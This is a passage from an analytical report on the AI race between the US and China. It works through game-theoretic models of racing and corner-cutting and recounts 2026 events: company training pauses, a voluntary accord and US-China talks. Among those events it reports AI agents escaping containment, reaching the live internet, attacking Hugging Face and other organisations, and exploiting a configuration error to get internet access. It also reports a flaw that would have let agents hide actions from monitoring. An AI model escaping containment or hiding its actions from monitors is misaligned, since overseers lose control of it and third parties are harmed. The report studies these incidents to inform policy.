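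### The danger of falling behind

The best argument for racing is that defeat might be permanent, in which case a country that had held back could not correct its mistake. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, expects states with superintelligence to have "complete dominance" over those without it.

Holding back might not make the world safer. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance that its own system would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers a Chinese system equally bad whether or not China controls it. A government that thinks this way will go ahead unless something, perhaps an agreement with inspections, brings the chance of a Chinese system below 10%.

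A state with a large lead could also slow down to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival that far behind would have the strongest reason to attack, and that a close race leaves no time to spare. This seems right if superintelligence would give the leader a decisive advantage. If the advantage would be smaller, the rival would have less reason to attack, but the leader would also have less reason to hurry.

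### Superweapon or general-purpose technology

People who argue that AI could bring dominance treat it as a superweapon. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could find an enemy's missile submarines or make missile defence work, either of which would undermine nuclear deterrence. They also think superintelligence would speed up every later military invention.

Other people compare AI to electricity. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that if AI improves gradually, a state can stay competitive without being at the forefront, and gains most by spreading the technology through its economy and armed forces. States could then tolerate coming second, which would remove one of the main reasons for a dangerous race.

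But a general-purpose technology is much harder to give up. The American germ programme earned nothing, and even the Joint Chiefs soon stopped defending it. AI companies earn large revenues, and their products are useful to people with no interest in weapons. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, President Trump said he was open to "reasonable" regulation but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

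Scher and colleagues try to separate the two by banning only work towards superintelligence. This is harder in practice than on paper, because a model that earns a company money is usually also a step towards a more capable one.

### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competition might erode safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

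A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 it doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that takes slightly fewer precautions gains s × e/μ for each unit of safety it gives up, because it is more likely to win. It loses 1/n, where n is the number of teams, because it has that chance of winning and causing the disaster itself. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain and loss are equal:

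s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1 and two teams that are complete enemies, s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If two teams are only half as hostile, they choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

Armstrong and colleagues found that the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two enemies know how skilled they both are, because whoever is ahead has more reason to cut corners when the other is close behind. This complicates the case for governments being open with each other, but inspectors could check whether a forbidden project exists without revealing how good its engineers are.

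The model is very simple. It assumes that safety always slows a team down, although customers may prefer a system that does what they ask. It also assumes that no team can stay out of the race.

### When racing pays

An example invented for this report adds the choice to hold back. Two governments each decide whether to race. If both hold back, each gets 0. The winner of a race gets 10, the loser gets −10, and a catastrophe gives each government −100. A lone racer causes a catastrophe with probability p. If both race, they hurry more, so the probability rises to 1.5p, and each has an equal chance of winning if there is no catastrophe.

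If the rival holds back, racing is worth:

(1 − p) × 10 − 100p = 10 − 110p

This is better than 0 when p is below 1/11, or about 9%.

If the rival races, holding back is worth:

(1 − p) × (−10) − 100p = −10 − 90p

Racing is then worth −150p, because the chances of winning and losing cancel out. Racing is better than holding back when p is below 1/6, or about 17%.

| Chance of catastrophe (p) | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Best choice |
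|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hold back: 0. Race: 4.5 | Hold back: −14.5. Race: −7.5 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 12% | Hold back: 0. Race: −3.2 | Hold back: −20.8. Race: −18 | Do what the rival does |
| 20% | Hold back: 0. Race: −12 | Hold back: −28. Race: −30 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

At a 5% risk, both governments race and each ends up with −7.5, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. At 12%, they are in what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, where each would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. At 20%, both hold back without a treaty.

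Governments act on their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which may be wrong. If one government believes 5% and the other 12%, the first races, and the second then races too, even though it was willing to hold back. If both believe 5% and the real figure is 20%, they race into a 30% chance of catastrophe. Experts' estimates of p differ by much more than the gap between 5% and 20%, so each government could easily find a respectable scientist to support its choice.

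Inspections help in different ways at different levels of risk. At a 12% risk, a government should hold back if it is at least 47% sure that its rival will too. At a 5% risk, it would cheat on an agreement if it could do so unnoticed. But if the rival might catch it early enough to join the race on equal terms, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of getting caught is below 37.5%. Even imperfect inspections might therefore be enough to prevent cheating without any threat of force.

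The threat of sabotage lowers a lone racer's threshold only if sabotage harms the racer beyond stopping the project. An even chance of the rival stopping the project halves both the possible gain and the risk of catastrophe, so the threshold stays at 1/11. If each successful act of sabotage also does damage worth 5, the threshold falls to 1/22.

The thresholds depend just as much on the other payoffs:

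- If losing costs 50 instead of 10, a government will still race alone only below 1/11, but it will race against a racing rival up to 43%. Fear of defeat makes the trust dilemma much wider.
- If winning is worth 50, perhaps because AI is so profitable, racing pays below 33% whatever the rival does.
- If a catastrophe costs 1,000, the thresholds fall to about 1% and 2%.

Someone who thinks catastrophe would mean human extinction might choose a far larger number than 1,000, so the two governments could agree about p and still make different choices.

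### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after a model escaped containment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra about two weeks later.

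The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, agents that OpenAI had told to attack its defences escaped their containment and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

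The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that during an earlier review, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other flaws. Agents could have used one of these flaws to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

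Anthropic also stopped outside hacking tests of its models that summer and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

These pauses are good evidence that danger to a developer can make it stop for a while. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would stay stopped while a competitor overtook it, since a developer loses little ground in 11 days. Fear of the AI may not have been the only motive. The agents had attacked other organisations, and OpenAI has told more than 100 of them about unauthorised activity, so it also had to consider its customers, the courts and the government. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a bigger sacrifice than either pause.

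In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Neither company promised to slow down on its own.

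A developer in the middle range of the example would behave roughly this way. Amodei has put the chance of losing control of superintelligence at 10 to 20%, and a government in the example that put it at 12% would race only if its rival did. But a company near the front of a race would also benefit from an agreement that stopped others from catching up, so his proposal is consistent with self-interest as well as fear.

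On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that broke it to gain an advantage would lose little except its reputation.

### Washington and Beijing

The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China in September and said the two sides would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to use it to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

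Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to make sure AI "always remains under human control". They promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

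Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that AI makes. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The commitment also covers how armed forces use AI, not how companies develop it. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test and was not ordered by any government.

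Bessent did not think the agreement would slow the competition. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he argues that American laboratories need to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence), and he has called the technology "almost completely good". In the example, these views correspond to a high value on winning and a low p, which together make a government race whatever its rival does.

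Some people inside the industry are more worried. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the sabotage proposal, is now Meta's chief AI officer. In an essay published on 22 November, he found it "hard to imagine" that humanity would keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, and he asked researchers to leave their "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence.

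The warning channel may be the most useful thing Washington and Beijing have agreed on so far. If an American system attacked Chinese computers on its own, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a prompt message could prevent a war. But the American government would have to know what had happened. In July, OpenAI took a week to find out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.
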